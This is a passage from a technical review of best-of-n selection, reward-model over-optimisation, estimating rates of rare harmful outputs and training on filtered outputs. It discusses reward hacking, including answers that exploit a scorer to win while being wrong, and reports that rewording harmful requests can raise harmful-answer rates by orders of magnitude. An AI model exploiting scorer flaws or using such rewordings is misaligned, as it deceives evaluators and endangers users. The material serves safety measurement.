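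Even when correct answers dominate the upper tail of scores, the chance of picking a wrong answer shrinks much more slowly than the chance that a batch contains no correct answer, which shrinks exponentially with n. Yano and colleagues show that with normal scores, the chance of picking a wrong answer shrinks roughly as a power of n, with exponent (σc/σw)² − 1, where σc and σw are the SDs of correct and incorrect answers' scores. If σc is 1.2 times σw, the exponent is 0.44, so reducing errors tenfold would take nearly 200 times as many samples, ignoring factors that change more slowly.

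### The crossover

To estimate when incorrect answers catch up, Yano and colleagues use the √(2 ln n) approximation for the best of n normal draws. With means μc and μw, the two maxima are equal when

μc + σc√(2 ln n) = μw + σw√(2 ln n).

Solving for n gives the crossover

n* = exp[(μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²)].

For a mean gap of 1, n* = exp(1/0.18), or about 259, when the SD gap is 0.3, and exp(1/0.5), or about 7, when the SD gap is 0.5. The difference is large because the exponent has the square of the SD gap in its denominator.

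The next table gives the accuracy of best-of-n when half of the base model's answers are correct, correct answers score one point higher on average than incorrect ones, and the scores of correct answers have an SD of 1.

| Samples | Incorrect SD 1.0 | Incorrect SD 1.3 | Incorrect SD 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 74% | 68% | 64% |
| 16 | 87% | 71% | 60% |
| 64 | 93% | 69% | 49% |
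| 256 | 96% | 64% | 35% |
| 1,024 | 97% | 57% | 21% |
| 4,096 | 98% | 48% | 10% |

When the scores of incorrect answers have a standard deviation of 1.3, accuracy peaks at about n = 16. An answer with a score of 2.4 has a 73% chance of being correct, compared with 42% for a score of 5 and 17% for a score of 6. As n increases beyond 16, the highest score falls more often in the range where incorrect answers are more common than correct ones.

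Yano and colleagues describe n* as a rough scale rather than the exact best n, though they report that it agreed well with the best n in their simulations. In the table, the two are close in only one case. With an incorrect SD of 1.5, n* is 7 and the true peak is at about 5. With an SD of 1.3, n* is 259, far beyond the peak at 16. n* is also not the point where correct and incorrect answers are equally likely to win, which is at about n = 60 in the first case and 3,000 in the second. Because √(2 ln n) is too high, both groups reach high scores at larger n than the formula implies. Stopping at n* would still be much better than continuing to 4,096, though in the second case accuracy would be about seven percentage points lower than at the peak.

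### Real reward models

Yano and colleagues tested the theory on 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model, with 10,000 answers per pair. The problems came from school and competition mathematics, formal proofs and programming contests. They scored the answers with six reward models that ranked highly on RewardBench 2.

In the average score distributions for each reward model in three settings, correct answers had the higher mean in all 18 combinations, and incorrect answers had the larger variance in 16. Both conditions for an eventual decline held for about 71% of individual pairs.

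Accuracy may only start to decline at too large an n to matter, just as the cutoff where two groups cross may lie beyond any real score. On answers by the model Pythia-12B to competition mathematics problems, the reward model RAMO scored correct answers an average of 1.9 points higher than incorrect ones, with SDs of about 1.9 for correct and 2.6 for incorrect answers. The formula then gives a crossover of about 40. For a reward model from the Allen Institute for AI, the average difference was 1.5 points, but the SDs were almost equal, at 1.52 and 1.58, and the crossover is a number with more than 40 digits. These figures are averages across problems, and on some problems accuracy did fall within the range tested.

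### Stopping before the decline

A user doesn't know which answers are correct and so can't compute n* directly from the two groups. Yano and colleagues instead fit a mixture of two normal distributions to the scores seen so far, and assume that the part with the higher mean contains the correct answers. If the other part has the larger SD, they estimate n*, stop once they have drawn that many samples, and return the answer with the highest score. The rule never stops before 32 samples, because the approximation is unreliable for small n.

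The table shows Yano and colleagues' results for four reward models, with a limit of 8,192 samples. "Declining problems" are those they classed as showing reward hacking.

| Reward model | All problems, no early stop | All problems, early stop | Declining problems at n = 32 | Declining problems, no early stop | Declining problems, early stop | Samples saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Qwen3-1.7B | 37.3% | 37.3% | 15.8% | 3.7% | 7.9% | 28% |
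| Skywork Qwen3-4B | 37.5% | 37.6% | 25.2% | 17.9% | 20.0% | 21% |
| Skywork Qwen3-8B | 39.5% | 39.4% | 15.7% | 4.9% | 8.6% | 28% |
| Allen Institute RB2 | 34.3% | 35.0% | 19.0% | 5.7% | 11.6% | 32% |

The rule's main benefit is that it saves between a fifth and a third of the samples while barely changing overall accuracy. On the declining problems, it prevents only about 30 to 45% of the loss between n = 32 and n = 8,192. Drawing 32 samples for every problem would prevent more of that loss but would reduce overall accuracy, for example from 39.5% to 33.5% with the largest Skywork model in the table.

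The figures at 8,192 probably exaggerate how regular the decline is. Each simulated batch for a problem came from the same pool of 10,000 answers, so more than half of the batches contain the pool's highest-scoring answer. If that answer is wrong, accuracy on the problem falls sharply, but another pool might have had a correct answer at the top.

Yano and colleagues also compared their rule with five versions of an earlier stopping method, using the same average amount of compute. With 64 samples per problem, the methods performed practically the same. With 1,024, their rule reached 33.9%, compared with 32.2% for the best of the earlier versions.

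### How far the assumptions hold

Independence is the assumption most likely to hold. Samples are independent if the system generates each answer separately from the same prompt with the same settings. A factor that all answers to a prompt share, such as the prompt's difficulty, cannot determine which one is selected. It does matter for averages over many prompts, since the curves for some prompts may rise while others fall. Independence fails if the model's earlier answers are included in its context when it generates the next one, or if several answers branch off from the same opening paragraphs.

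The theory also assumes that n is large enough for the number of correct answers to be close to np. On a problem where one answer in 1,000 is correct, 90% of batches of 100 contain no correct answer. The reward model cannot affect accuracy in those batches, whatever the shape of the two tails.

The assumption of normality fits much less well. In tests on Pythia-12B's answers to competition mathematics, RAMO's scores for incorrect answers were consistent with a normal distribution on only about 5% of problems, compared with 45% for Skywork's Llama-based reward model. Skewed distributions usually fit better. The general theory allows other distributions, but the formula for n* and the stopping rule assume normality. Even a good overall fit would leave doubt about that assumption, because best-of-n depends on the extreme upper tail, where there are few data.

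The shape of the score distributions' tails can change the accuracy that best-of-n approaches as n grows. Suppose half the answers are correct, correct answers score one point higher on average, and both groups have an SD of 1. With normal tails, accuracy approaches 100%. With Laplace tails, a high-scoring answer is about 4.1 times as likely to be correct as incorrect, however high its score, so accuracy never exceeds about 80%. Yano and colleagues expect such an intermediate limit to be very rare, which is true for normal scores. But Laplace tails produce one whenever the two groups have equal spreads, and power-law tails do so when the groups have the same exponent.

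The two-part mixture can fail because its parts may not correspond to correct and incorrect answers. Incorrect answers had the higher mean in about 11% of pairs, but this usually does no harm because the rule stops early only if the lower-scoring part has the larger SD. Both conditions held in 1.4% of pairs, where stopping early would be harmful. Requiring the means to differ by at least one point would reduce this to 0.4% and keep about four fifths of the pairs where stopping could help.

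Some kinds of incorrect answer may also be rare. Suppose one answer in 10,000 contains a trick that gives it the highest possible score. The first 100 samples have a 99% chance of containing no such answers, so a mixture fitted to them will probably not include them. Best-of-n sampling selects an answer with the trick about 10% of the time at n = 1,000 and about 63% of the time at n = 10,000. A stopping rule based on ordinary wrong answers cannot detect this risk in advance, but a firm limit on n does limit it, because of the n-fold bound.

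### Calibrating how strongly to select

Khalaf and colleagues choose n without assuming that scores are normally distributed. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, takes a sample of answers scored by both the reward model and a more reliable judge, such as a larger model that is too expensive for everyday use. It converts the reward-model scores to percentiles, uses the reliable scores to estimate the curve q(n), and finds the n at which the curve stops rising.

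It is hard to obtain enough reliable scores at the very top. The value of q(1,000) depends mainly on answers in the top 0.1%, and a random sample of 1,000 judged answers contains about one of them. If mistakes occur only in even rarer answers, the calibration will miss them.

The same algorithm can tune two gentler selection rules. Soft best-of-n draws n answers and picks one at random, with probability proportional to exp(λ × score). A λ of zero ignores the scores, and a very large λ gives ordinary best-of-n. With a λ of 1, an answer that scores one point more than its only rival wins 73% of the time. Best-of-Poisson draws a random number of answers and returns the highest-scoring one. It comes very close to the theoretically ideal trade-off between a higher reward-model score and a smaller KL divergence, but this trade-off is ideal for the proxy score, not necessarily for true quality.

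In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues used 60,000 answers to a single prompt and altered the reward model so that higher scores meant lower quality among the top 5%. From about n = 50, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen λ gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n. They also trained small reward models on judgments from a gold-standard model, in some cases with a quarter of the labels wrong. When over-optimisation appeared, tuning found the setting with the highest true reward, but when the trained reward model always disagreed with the gold standard, the best choice was not to select at all.

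### Distrusting extreme scores

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure a reward model's error by ε², its average squared error over the base model's answers. A small ε² does not guarantee a small error over the selected answers. Selection can make an answer at most n times as common, so the average squared error over the selected answers can be as high as nε². Suppose quality runs from 0 to 1, and the reward model scores every answer correctly except a worthless one that appears once in 10,000 samples, which it gives a perfect score. The reward model's root-mean-square error is only 0.01, but if no other answer scores as high, best-of-n selects the worthless answer 63% of the time at n = 10,000.

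Their other central quantity, coverage, measures how often the base model already produces good answers. If good answers make up a fraction c of its output, the coverage coefficient is 1/c. They prove that, in the worst case, every selection method falls short of the desired quality by at least a quarter of ε/√c. If 1% of answers are good and ε is 0.02, the worst-case shortfall is at least 0.05, however many samples the method draws. Best-of-n can roughly match this limit when n is well chosen and coverage meets a strict condition, but it gets worse when n is too large.

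Huang and colleagues propose an alternative called InferenceTimePessimism. It is more likely to accept samples with higher scores, but it penalises moving too far from the base model's distribution. They prove that its quality does not decline as n increases. In their tests on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell, while that of their method levelled off. The user still has to choose the strength of the penalty, and too strong a penalty discards useful information from the reward model.

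*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) asks whether average squared error is the right measure of a reward model. The doubt is reasonable, because doubling all scores can greatly increase the squared error without changing which answer best-of-n picks. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies the same pessimistic principle in a different form and reports that accuracy on GSM8K kept improving with n, while the accuracy of ordinary best-of-n again rose and then fell.

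*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) argues that how pessimistic a selector should be depends on the tail of the reward model's scores. The selector can trust high scores more when they are very rare and should be more careful when many answers score near the maximum. Yano and colleagues object that the overall tail does not settle this, because selection keeps helping if the high-scoring answers are mostly correct. Their objection is sound, but a selector can observe the overall tail without knowing which answers are correct, whereas it has to guess the separate tails for correct and incorrect answers or learn them from labelled data.

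Early evidence for using a penalty on the KL divergence as a safeguard was weak. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* reports that in reinforcement learning, where training changes the model itself to obtain higher scores, the penalty brought no measurable gain in gold score for a given KL divergence. The paper also found that reinforcement learning improved and over-optimised more slowly than best-of-n as the KL divergence grew, so equal KL divergences do not imply equally strong selection.

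Developers can also reduce the problem by training the reward model on more human judgments. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) extends the earlier formulas to include the amount of this data. In tests with a gold-standard model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, the resulting law explained 97 to 99% of the variation in the results for both best-of-n and a smoother form of reweighting. A developer could use such a law to decide whether to spend the next part of the budget on more samples or a better scorer, provided that real human judgments behave like the gold-standard model's.

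## How often rare outputs appear across many prompts and samples

A widely used language model writes so many answers that even very rare outputs turn up regularly. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier et al., 2026) cites a figure of over 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT. At that volume, an output that appears in one answer per million would appear about 2,500 times a day. Developers want to know the rate of such outputs before release, when they can test only a tiny fraction of that many answers.

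### The chance of at least one occurrence

Let q be the probability that a single sample contains the output. The chance that n independent samples all miss it is (1 − q)ⁿ, so the chance that it appears at least once is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

The chance that an output with probability q appears at least once in n independent samples is close to nq when nq is well below 1. If q is one in 10,000, then 100 samples have a 1.0% chance of containing the output. The approximation fails for larger n. For 10,000 samples it gives 100%, but the actual chance is 63%, and it takes about 30,000 samples to reach 95%. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses the approximation for a million queries a day and an output with a rate of one in a million. The output then occurs once a day on average, but 37% of days have no occurrences.

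### When rates differ between prompts

A model may produce an output often for some prompts and almost never for others. Suppose the output's probability q is 0.1 for 0.1% of prompts and one in a million for the rest. The average rate is then about one in 10,000. The table shows the chance of seeing the output at least once.

| Samples | All from one random prompt | Each from a different random prompt |
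|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 0.07% | 0.10% |
| 100 | 0.11% | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | 1.1% | 64% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | practically 100% |

The last column also gives the result if every prompt had the average rate. With 100 samples from one random prompt, the chance of seeing the output at least once is about a ninth as large, because it depends almost entirely on whether the prompt is one of the rare high-rate ones. As with the correlated draws earlier, the expected number of occurrences is the same in both columns, but occurrences cluster when all the samples come from one prompt. When the output appears among those 100 samples, it appears about nine times on average. If one answer to a random prompt contains the output, a second answer to the same prompt has about a 10% chance of containing it, a thousand times the average rate.

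Nearly all occurrences also come from high-rate prompts. Of a million samples from random prompts, about 1,000 come from high-rate prompts and contain the output 100 times, while the other 999,000 contain it about once. A developer who could identify and block the high-rate prompts, which are one in a thousand, would therefore remove 99% of occurrences.

A tester who can draw 100,000 samples could use 100,000 prompts once each, and would see the rare output about ten times. If she instead sampled 1,000 prompts 100 times each, she would have a one-in-three chance of never seeing it, because a set of 1,000 prompts often contains no high-rate prompt. But with only one sample per prompt, she could not tell whether the ten prompts that produced the output have unusually high rates or every prompt has a rate of one in 10,000. She could find out by sampling those ten prompts another 100 times each.

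Real rates can vary more than in this example, even between prompts with the same meaning. Angell and colleagues took 309 harmful requests, had another model reword each one 25 times, and estimated the rate of harmful answers for every version. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, the estimate was about one in 8 million for the original wording and 28% for the rewording with the highest rate. Picking the highest of 25 exaggerates the typical effect of rewording, and checking an estimate of one in 8 million would take tens of millions of samples. Still, with differences of several orders of magnitude, the rate for one wording is a poor guide to the rate for the request as a whole.

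### Power-law gains from repeated sampling

The same variation determines how much a model gains from repeated attempts at a set of problems. On any single problem, the chance that all k attempts fail shrinks exponentially with k, but researchers who averaged over many problems found much slower gains that followed a power law. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, trace the difference to problems with very low success rates.

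After k attempts, the model has probably solved most problems whose success rate is well above 1/k, and the unsolved ones mostly have rates below 1/k. The share still unsolved therefore depends on how many problems have rates near zero. If the share of problems with a rate below p is proportional to pᵇ for small p, the share unsolved after k attempts shrinks in proportion to k⁻ᵇ. For example, if success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, b is 1 and the expected share unsolved is exactly 1/(k + 1), which is 9% after ten attempts and 1% after 100. A problem with a success rate of one half has only a 0.1% chance of remaining unsolved after ten attempts.

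Schaeffer and colleagues prove that this condition on the lowest rates is sufficient for a power law and, under mild further assumptions, necessary. They tested the explanation on 128 competition mathematics problems that the Pythia family of language models had attempted 10,000 times each. For every problem, failure shrank exponentially. For the average they fitted the curve

−ln(success rate) = a·k⁻ᵇ,

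where b rose from 0.194 for the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, to 0.370 for the largest, with 12 billion. The fitted curves imply the following average success rates.

| Attempts per problem | Pythia 70M | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 1.6% |
| 100 | 3.7% | 47% |
| 10,000 | 26% | 87% |

Halving the left-hand side of the formula takes 6.5 times as many attempts for the largest model and about 36 times as many for the smallest. These success rates count a problem as solved if any attempt is correct, so a system that has to pick one answer can match them only with a perfect scorer.

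An exception in another data set supports this explanation. When Schaeffer and colleagues looked at unwanted answers instead of mathematics, the curve for Llama 3 8B fell faster than any power law. That model gave at least one unwanted answer to every prompt within the sampling limit, so its prompts did not cluster at rates near zero.

The power law cannot continue indefinitely for a fixed set of problems. Once k is much larger than one divided by the lowest success rate, the hardest problem accounts for most of the average failure rate, which then also shrinks exponentially. If the model can never solve some of the problems, the average levels off instead. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that the pattern partly reflects people designing benchmarks to include problems of varied difficulty, and that researchers pay more attention to results that follow a neat law.

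The explanation also gives a way to predict the curve with less compute. Schaeffer and colleagues count the problems with no successes in the sample, whose success rates are unknown, and fit a distribution of success rates that matches this count. They then calculate the curve from that distribution. On artificial data with a known exponent, this method's relative error was about a tenth of the error from fitting a line to the observed averages.

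### What a test with no occurrences can rule out

If 1,000 independent samples contain no example of an output, its rate may still be well above zero. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the rate at which a clean result would have a probability of only 5%. Setting (1 − q)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

For 1,000 samples the limit is 0.3%, and an output with that rate would appear about 3,000 times in a million answers. Ruling out a rate above one in a million takes about 3 million samples in which the output never appears.

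The calculation requires independent samples from the population of interest. A thousand clean answers to one prompt limit the rate for that prompt only. Getting the same limit on the average rate over prompts requires one clean answer to each of 1,000 random prompts. Suppose a tester instead takes 100 samples from each of ten random prompts and never sees the output. If each prompt produced the output either always or never, every sample after the first from a prompt would add no information. The tester would then have only ten independent observations, and the upper limit on the average rate would be 26%, rather than the 0.3% that applies to 1,000 independent samples.

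A test that finds only a few occurrences also gives an imprecise estimate. Ten occurrences in 10,000 samples give an estimated rate of 0.1%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.05% to 0.18%. Schaeffer and colleagues warn against using such estimates directly in the at-least-once formula. If the true rate is 0.1%, the chance of at least one occurrence in 1,000 samples is 63%. But if many testers each estimated the rate from 1,000 samples and applied the formula, their answers would average about 47%. The formula's result rises more slowly as the rate increases, so overestimates of the rate raise the average less than underestimates lower it.

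### Extrapolating from a small test

A developer may have to forecast the highest rate among 100,000 prompts from a test of 1,000. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, do this by assuming that the tail of the distribution of rates has a regular shape. Let Q(n) be the rate that one prompt in n exceeds. Under their assumption, which comes from extreme value theory,

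−ln Q(n) = A·n⁻ᶜ

for large n, where A and c are constants. On suitable logarithmic scales this is a straight line, which they fit to the ten prompts with the highest rates and extend to larger n.

Suppose that in a test one prompt in 100 has a rate above one in a million, and one prompt in 1,000 has a rate above one in 10,000. The negative natural logarithms of these rates are 13.8 and 9.2, so a tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the negative logarithm by two thirds. If this pattern holds, the forecast rate is about 0.2% for one prompt in 10,000, 1.7% for one in 100,000 and 6.5% for one in a million.

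Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models, mostly using the probability of one specific harmful text, which they could calculate without sampling. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest rate among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. About 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, and 34% were too low. For comparison, they fitted a normal curve to transformed rates from the whole test set, and its forecasts were too low 72% of the time.

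The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of forecasts were off by at most one order of magnitude, the others must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method is therefore usually informative but sometimes badly wrong. Some of this error is unavoidable, because the highest rate among a random set of prompts depends on which prompts are in it.

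The method did better at forecasting how many prompts would exceed a given rate when hardly any in the test had exceeded it. Its typical error was a factor of about 6, compared with 2,000 or more for the normal curve.

Extrapolation fails if the test misses the high-rate part of the distribution. In the example with two kinds of prompt, a test of 100 prompts has a 90% chance of including no high-rate prompt. Every tested prompt then has a rate of one in a million, the fitted line is flat, and the forecast is one in a million for any number of prompts. But a set of 10,000 prompts would contain about ten with a rate of 0.1, which no calculation based on the 100 tested prompts could reveal.

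Measuring rates by sampling adds another error. If 1,000 prompts all have a true rate of 1% and the tester takes 100 samples from each, the highest measured rate will usually be 5 or 6%. A line fitted to the ten highest measured rates would partly reflect chance, so the tester should sample those prompts again before fitting it. In a smaller experiment with sampled answers, Jones and colleagues correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the highest rate would exceed 50%.

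Jones and colleagues also assume that future prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. But users may start using the model for something new, and people looking for harmful answers may change their prompts in response to what works. Jones and colleagues did not study such changes. Their largest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many prompts as the test. They expect the method to work at the scale of real use, but billions of prompts would be far beyond the range they checked.

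### Estimating very low rates

Estimating an output's rate q by direct sampling has a relative error of about 1/√(nq), where n is the number of samples, so an error of 10% requires about 100 occurrences. For a rate of one in 100,000, that means 10 million samples. Several methods published in 2026 need fewer samples because they make the output more common during the test and correct for the change afterwards.

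**Importance sampling.** Angell and colleagues sample from an altered copy of the model that produces the output more often. They weight each occurrence by the probability of that answer under the original model, divided by its probability under the altered one. If an answer is 1,000 times as likely under the altered model, it counts as one thousandth of an occurrence. The estimate is

(1/k)·Σ h(x)·p(x)/r(x),

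where k is the number of samples, h(x) is 1 if answer x contains the output and 0 if not, and p and r are the probabilities under the original and altered models. On average this equals the true rate.

They report matching the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and estimating rates of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples. The method requires access to the model's internal parameters and some extra computation to choose a good altered version of the model. The main risk is that the altered model makes only some forms of the output more common. If half of all occurrences take a form that remains rare, a test of 500 samples will probably miss them and give about half the true rate.

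The comparison with direct sampling is least reliable for the lowest rates. Angell and colleagues used 10,000 direct samples per query as the reference and left out queries with no occurrences in those samples. This biases the remaining reference rates upward when the true rates are low. If a query's true rate is one in 100,000, it stays in the comparison only if the output occurs at least once in the 10,000 samples, which makes its reference rate about ten times too high. Good agreement at rates of 1% is weak evidence of accuracy at one in a million.

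**Weighted ensemble sampling**, the method of Liu and colleagues, uses only the original model. It generates many answers in parallel and pauses at intervals to group the unfinished ones by how likely they seem to lead to the rare output, based on the model's internal activity. It then copies answers from small, promising groups and drops some from large, ordinary ones, adjusting the answers' weights to keep each group's total weight the same.

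Suppose 100 unfinished answers each have a weight of 0.01, and 2 of them look promising. The method might continue with 50 copies of the promising two, each with a weight of 0.02/50 = 0.0004, and 50 ordinary answers with larger weights. If 5 of the promising copies end up containing the output and no other answers do, the estimated rate is 5 × 0.0004 = 0.2%.

Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is right on average even when the groups separate the answers poorly, though poor grouping makes it less precise. They report that the method is more efficient and reliable than direct sampling on both small and large models. One advantage over importance sampling is that testers can reuse the same answers if they change the definition of the output. But the 50 copies in the example come from only two beginnings, so they provide much less information than 50 independent answers.

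Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, adapt techniques that physicists use to study unusual behaviour in molecules. They score each text and sample from a distribution weighted exponentially towards extreme scores, as in soft best-of-n. They repeatedly cut a text at some point, use the model to generate a new ending, and accept or reject the result by a rule that produces the desired distribution. They then combine samples from several weighting strengths to estimate probabilities under the original model, and calculate confidence intervals by resampling the data.

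The study demonstrates its method on a model with about 8 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories. It estimates how often the model writes text that is very hard to read, very probable or very improbable. Successive texts share their openings, so the method needs many of them, and the small model made it practical to generate millions. The study gives the most complete account of how to calculate errors, but it leaves uncertain how much computation the method would need on a large commercial model.

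**Staged selection of prompts.** In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate how often a rare output occurs across prompts, instead of across repeated answers to one prompt. They set the model to give the same answer each time it gets the same prompt, and measure how severe its behaviour is, for example by the length of an overlong answer. In each stage they keep the prompts with the most severe results, create variations of them, and continue with the variations that still meet the stage's cutoff. If three stages each keep a tenth of the prompts and 30% of the final prompts reach the target severity, the estimated probability is 0.1³ × 0.3 = 0.03%.

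The method needs no access to the model's inner workings, and Eshra and colleagues report estimates from as few as 200 evaluations. They applied it to ten open models and two commercial ones, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The prompts come from an artificial distribution built automatically from another model's vocabulary, so Eshra and colleagues warn that the probabilities do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use. The probabilities can help compare models under the same conditions, although they also vary with the choice of prompt distribution.

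| Method | What is random | Access needed | Reported cost or gain | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling | Answers, prompts or both | Answers only | – | Too few occurrences |
| Angell and colleagues | Answers to one prompt | Model parameters | 10–20 times fewer samples | Forms of the output that the altered model rarely produces |
| Liu and colleagues | Answers to one prompt | Internal activity | More efficient than direct sampling, no extra training | Many copies of few beginnings |
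| Dorman and colleagues | Answers to one prompt | Ability to rewrite an answer from any point | Shown on a very small model | Similar successive texts |
| Eshra and colleagues | Artificial prompts | Answers only | As few as 200 evaluations | Prompts unlike those of real users |

The figures in the cost column can't be used to rank the methods, because the methods estimate different quantities. A developer who wants the rate in actual use needs a representative set of prompts as well as an accurate rate for each. Angell and colleagues combined the two by estimating rates for 30% of their 7,725 reworded requests and using these to predict the highest rates among the rest. The predictions were accurate, but the random split probably put rewordings of the same request in both parts, which makes the task easier than predicting rates for new requests.

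All these methods also depend on the judge that decides whether an answer contains the output. For harmful content, the judge is usually another language model. When Angell and colleagues generated one answer to each of 313 harmful requests, always choosing the most probable next word, their judge classed Llama-3.1-8B's answer as harmful for 1.6% of requests. When they randomly sampled 10,000 answers to each request, the judge classed at least one as harmful for 74.0% of requests. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would produce a figure of 63% even if the model never gave a harmful answer.

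The actual error rate was probably lower, because the same judge flagged at least one answer for only 17.9% of requests to another model, Olmo-3-7B. If false alarms were equally likely for every request, their rate among Olmo's answers was at most about one in 50,000. That is low enough to measure a rate of one in 1,000 but not one in a million. People can check the few answers that the judge flags, but they would have to read a large sample of the rest to find the harmful answers it misses.

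## Training on filtered outputs

Best-of-n sampling does not change the language model, but engineers can also train the model on the selected outputs. The model generates a batch of outputs, and a filter keeps those above a cutoff or the best of every n for training. Engineers can then repeat the process with the newly trained model, so effects that are small in a single round can add up.

The same loop can form without anyone planning it. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) describe how image generators such as Midjourney offer four pictures for each request. Users enlarge the one they like best, and the public dataset JourneyDB contains only enlarged pictures. A developer who trains a model on that dataset is therefore training on best-of-4 outputs chosen by users.

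### How a cutoff changes the mix of prompts

A filter that applies one cutoff to all answers also selects among prompts. Suppose a model writes 1,000 answers to each of three prompts, and the scores for each prompt are normally distributed.

| Prompt | Mean score | SD | Expected number above 2 | Share of kept data | Expected number above 4 | Share of kept data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 23 | 8% | 0.03 | 0.6% |
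| B | 0 | 1.5 | 91 | 33% | 3.8 | 73% |
| C | 1 | 1 | 159 | 58% | 1.3 | 26% |

At a cutoff of 2, most of the kept answers come from prompt C, which has the highest mean score, but at a cutoff of 4, most come from prompt B, which has the largest spread. Prompt A almost disappears from the training data. The new model is therefore trained mainly on prompts that the old model already answered well, or on prompts whose scores vary widely, perhaps only because the scorer is noisy on them.

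A quota per prompt prevents this. If the engineers keep the best 20 answers to each prompt, each prompt accounts for a third of the data. But the lowest accepted score is then about 2.05 for A and 3.1 for B and C, so the balanced data includes weaker answers to A.

Quotas work less well when answers are either right or wrong. Suppose the model attempts three mathematics problems 100 times each, and its success rates are 50%, 5% and 0.1%. If the engineers keep every correct answer, the hardest problem supplies about 0.2% of the data on average. Keeping at most one correct answer per problem raises its share to about 5%. The hardest problem cannot supply an equal share, because nine times out of ten the model fails all 100 attempts. Requiring one answer from every problem would then put a wrong answer into the training data.

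A change in the mix of prompts can also help. In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) trained the language model Llama-2 on an eighth of a set of 307,000 news articles with human summaries. The model then summarised all the articles, and the researchers kept the article–summary pairs to which it gave the highest probability. A model trained on these pairs outperformed the original. Feng and colleagues attribute the gain to the change in which articles were in the training data, and suggest that this kind of filter tends to select examples that are easy to learn. In a mathematical task, the model chose among its own answers to each problem, which left the mix of problems unchanged, and its choices were no better than its usual answers.

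### Copying the kept outputs or fitting a curve to them

The effect of several rounds depends on how the model learns from the kept outputs. Two idealised learners mark out the range of possibilities.

A copying learner reproduces the distribution of the kept outputs exactly, so the effect of selection compounds over rounds. If F(s) is the share of outputs that score s or less, one round of best-of-n changes it to F(s)ⁿ, and k rounds change it to F(s) raised to the power nᵏ, the same as a single round of best-of-nᵏ. Each round can make an output at most n times as common, so five rounds of best-of-4, like one round of best-of-1,024, can make an output up to 1,024 times as common.

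A refitting learner keeps only the mean and SD of the selected outputs and generates the next batch from a normal curve with those values. If the filter keeps the top 10%, the cutoff z is 1.28 SDs above the mean and the selection intensity i is 1.75. The variance of the kept scores, as a fraction of the original variance, is

1 + zi − i² = 0.169,

so their SD is 41% of the original. The gain in the next round is therefore only 41% as large, and the total gain can never exceed 1.75/(1 − 0.41), or about 3 original SDs.

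| Rounds of keeping the top 10% | Copying learner, mean | Copying learner, SD | Refitting learner, mean | Refitting learner, SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.75 | 0.41 | 1.75 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 2.67 | 0.31 | 2.48 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 3.37 | 0.26 | 2.77 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 3.96 | 0.23 | 2.90 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 4.48 | 0.21 | 2.95 | 0.01 |

*All values are in original SDs, and the first batch has a mean of 0 and an SD of 1.*

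After ten rounds, the copying learner's mean is 6.5, while the refitting learner's is still just below 3. Stricter selection raises the refitting learner's limit but does not remove it. The limit is 2.0 when the filter keeps the top half and 3.9 when it keeps the top 1%.

The refitting learner stalls because it fits a bell curve to truncated scores, which do not follow one. The fitted curve puts about an eighth of new outputs below the old cutoff and has too thin an upper tail. In the kept data, 1.35% of outputs score above 3, but the refitted model produces such outputs only 0.12% of the time, slightly less than the original model's 0.135%. Outputs above 4 become more than a thousand times rarer than in the original model. One round of training can therefore raise the average score substantially while making the highest-scoring outputs rarer.

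A real language model can represent distributions far more complicated than a normal curve, but it learns from a limited sample and never copies it exactly. The two learners show why an engineer should track the spread of scores and the rate of very high scores as well as the average.

### Curated images and the effect of real data

Ferbach and colleagues model a user's choice among K images as soft best-of-n, in which an image with reward r has a weight of eʳ. The next model copies the distribution of the chosen images. Suppose half of the images show planes, and users give a plane twice the weight of anything else. If users choose from a very large number of images, each round doubles the odds of a plane, so the share of planes rises from 50% to 67%, then 80%, then 89%. With four images to choose from, the first round raises the share to 63%.

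Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of eʳ, where r is an image's reward, rises in every round by at least an amount proportional to the variance of eʳ. The average approaches the highest value the original model could reach, and the variance shrinks to zero. In this theory, the loop ends at the original distribution restricted to the images with the highest reward, so differences among those images survive.

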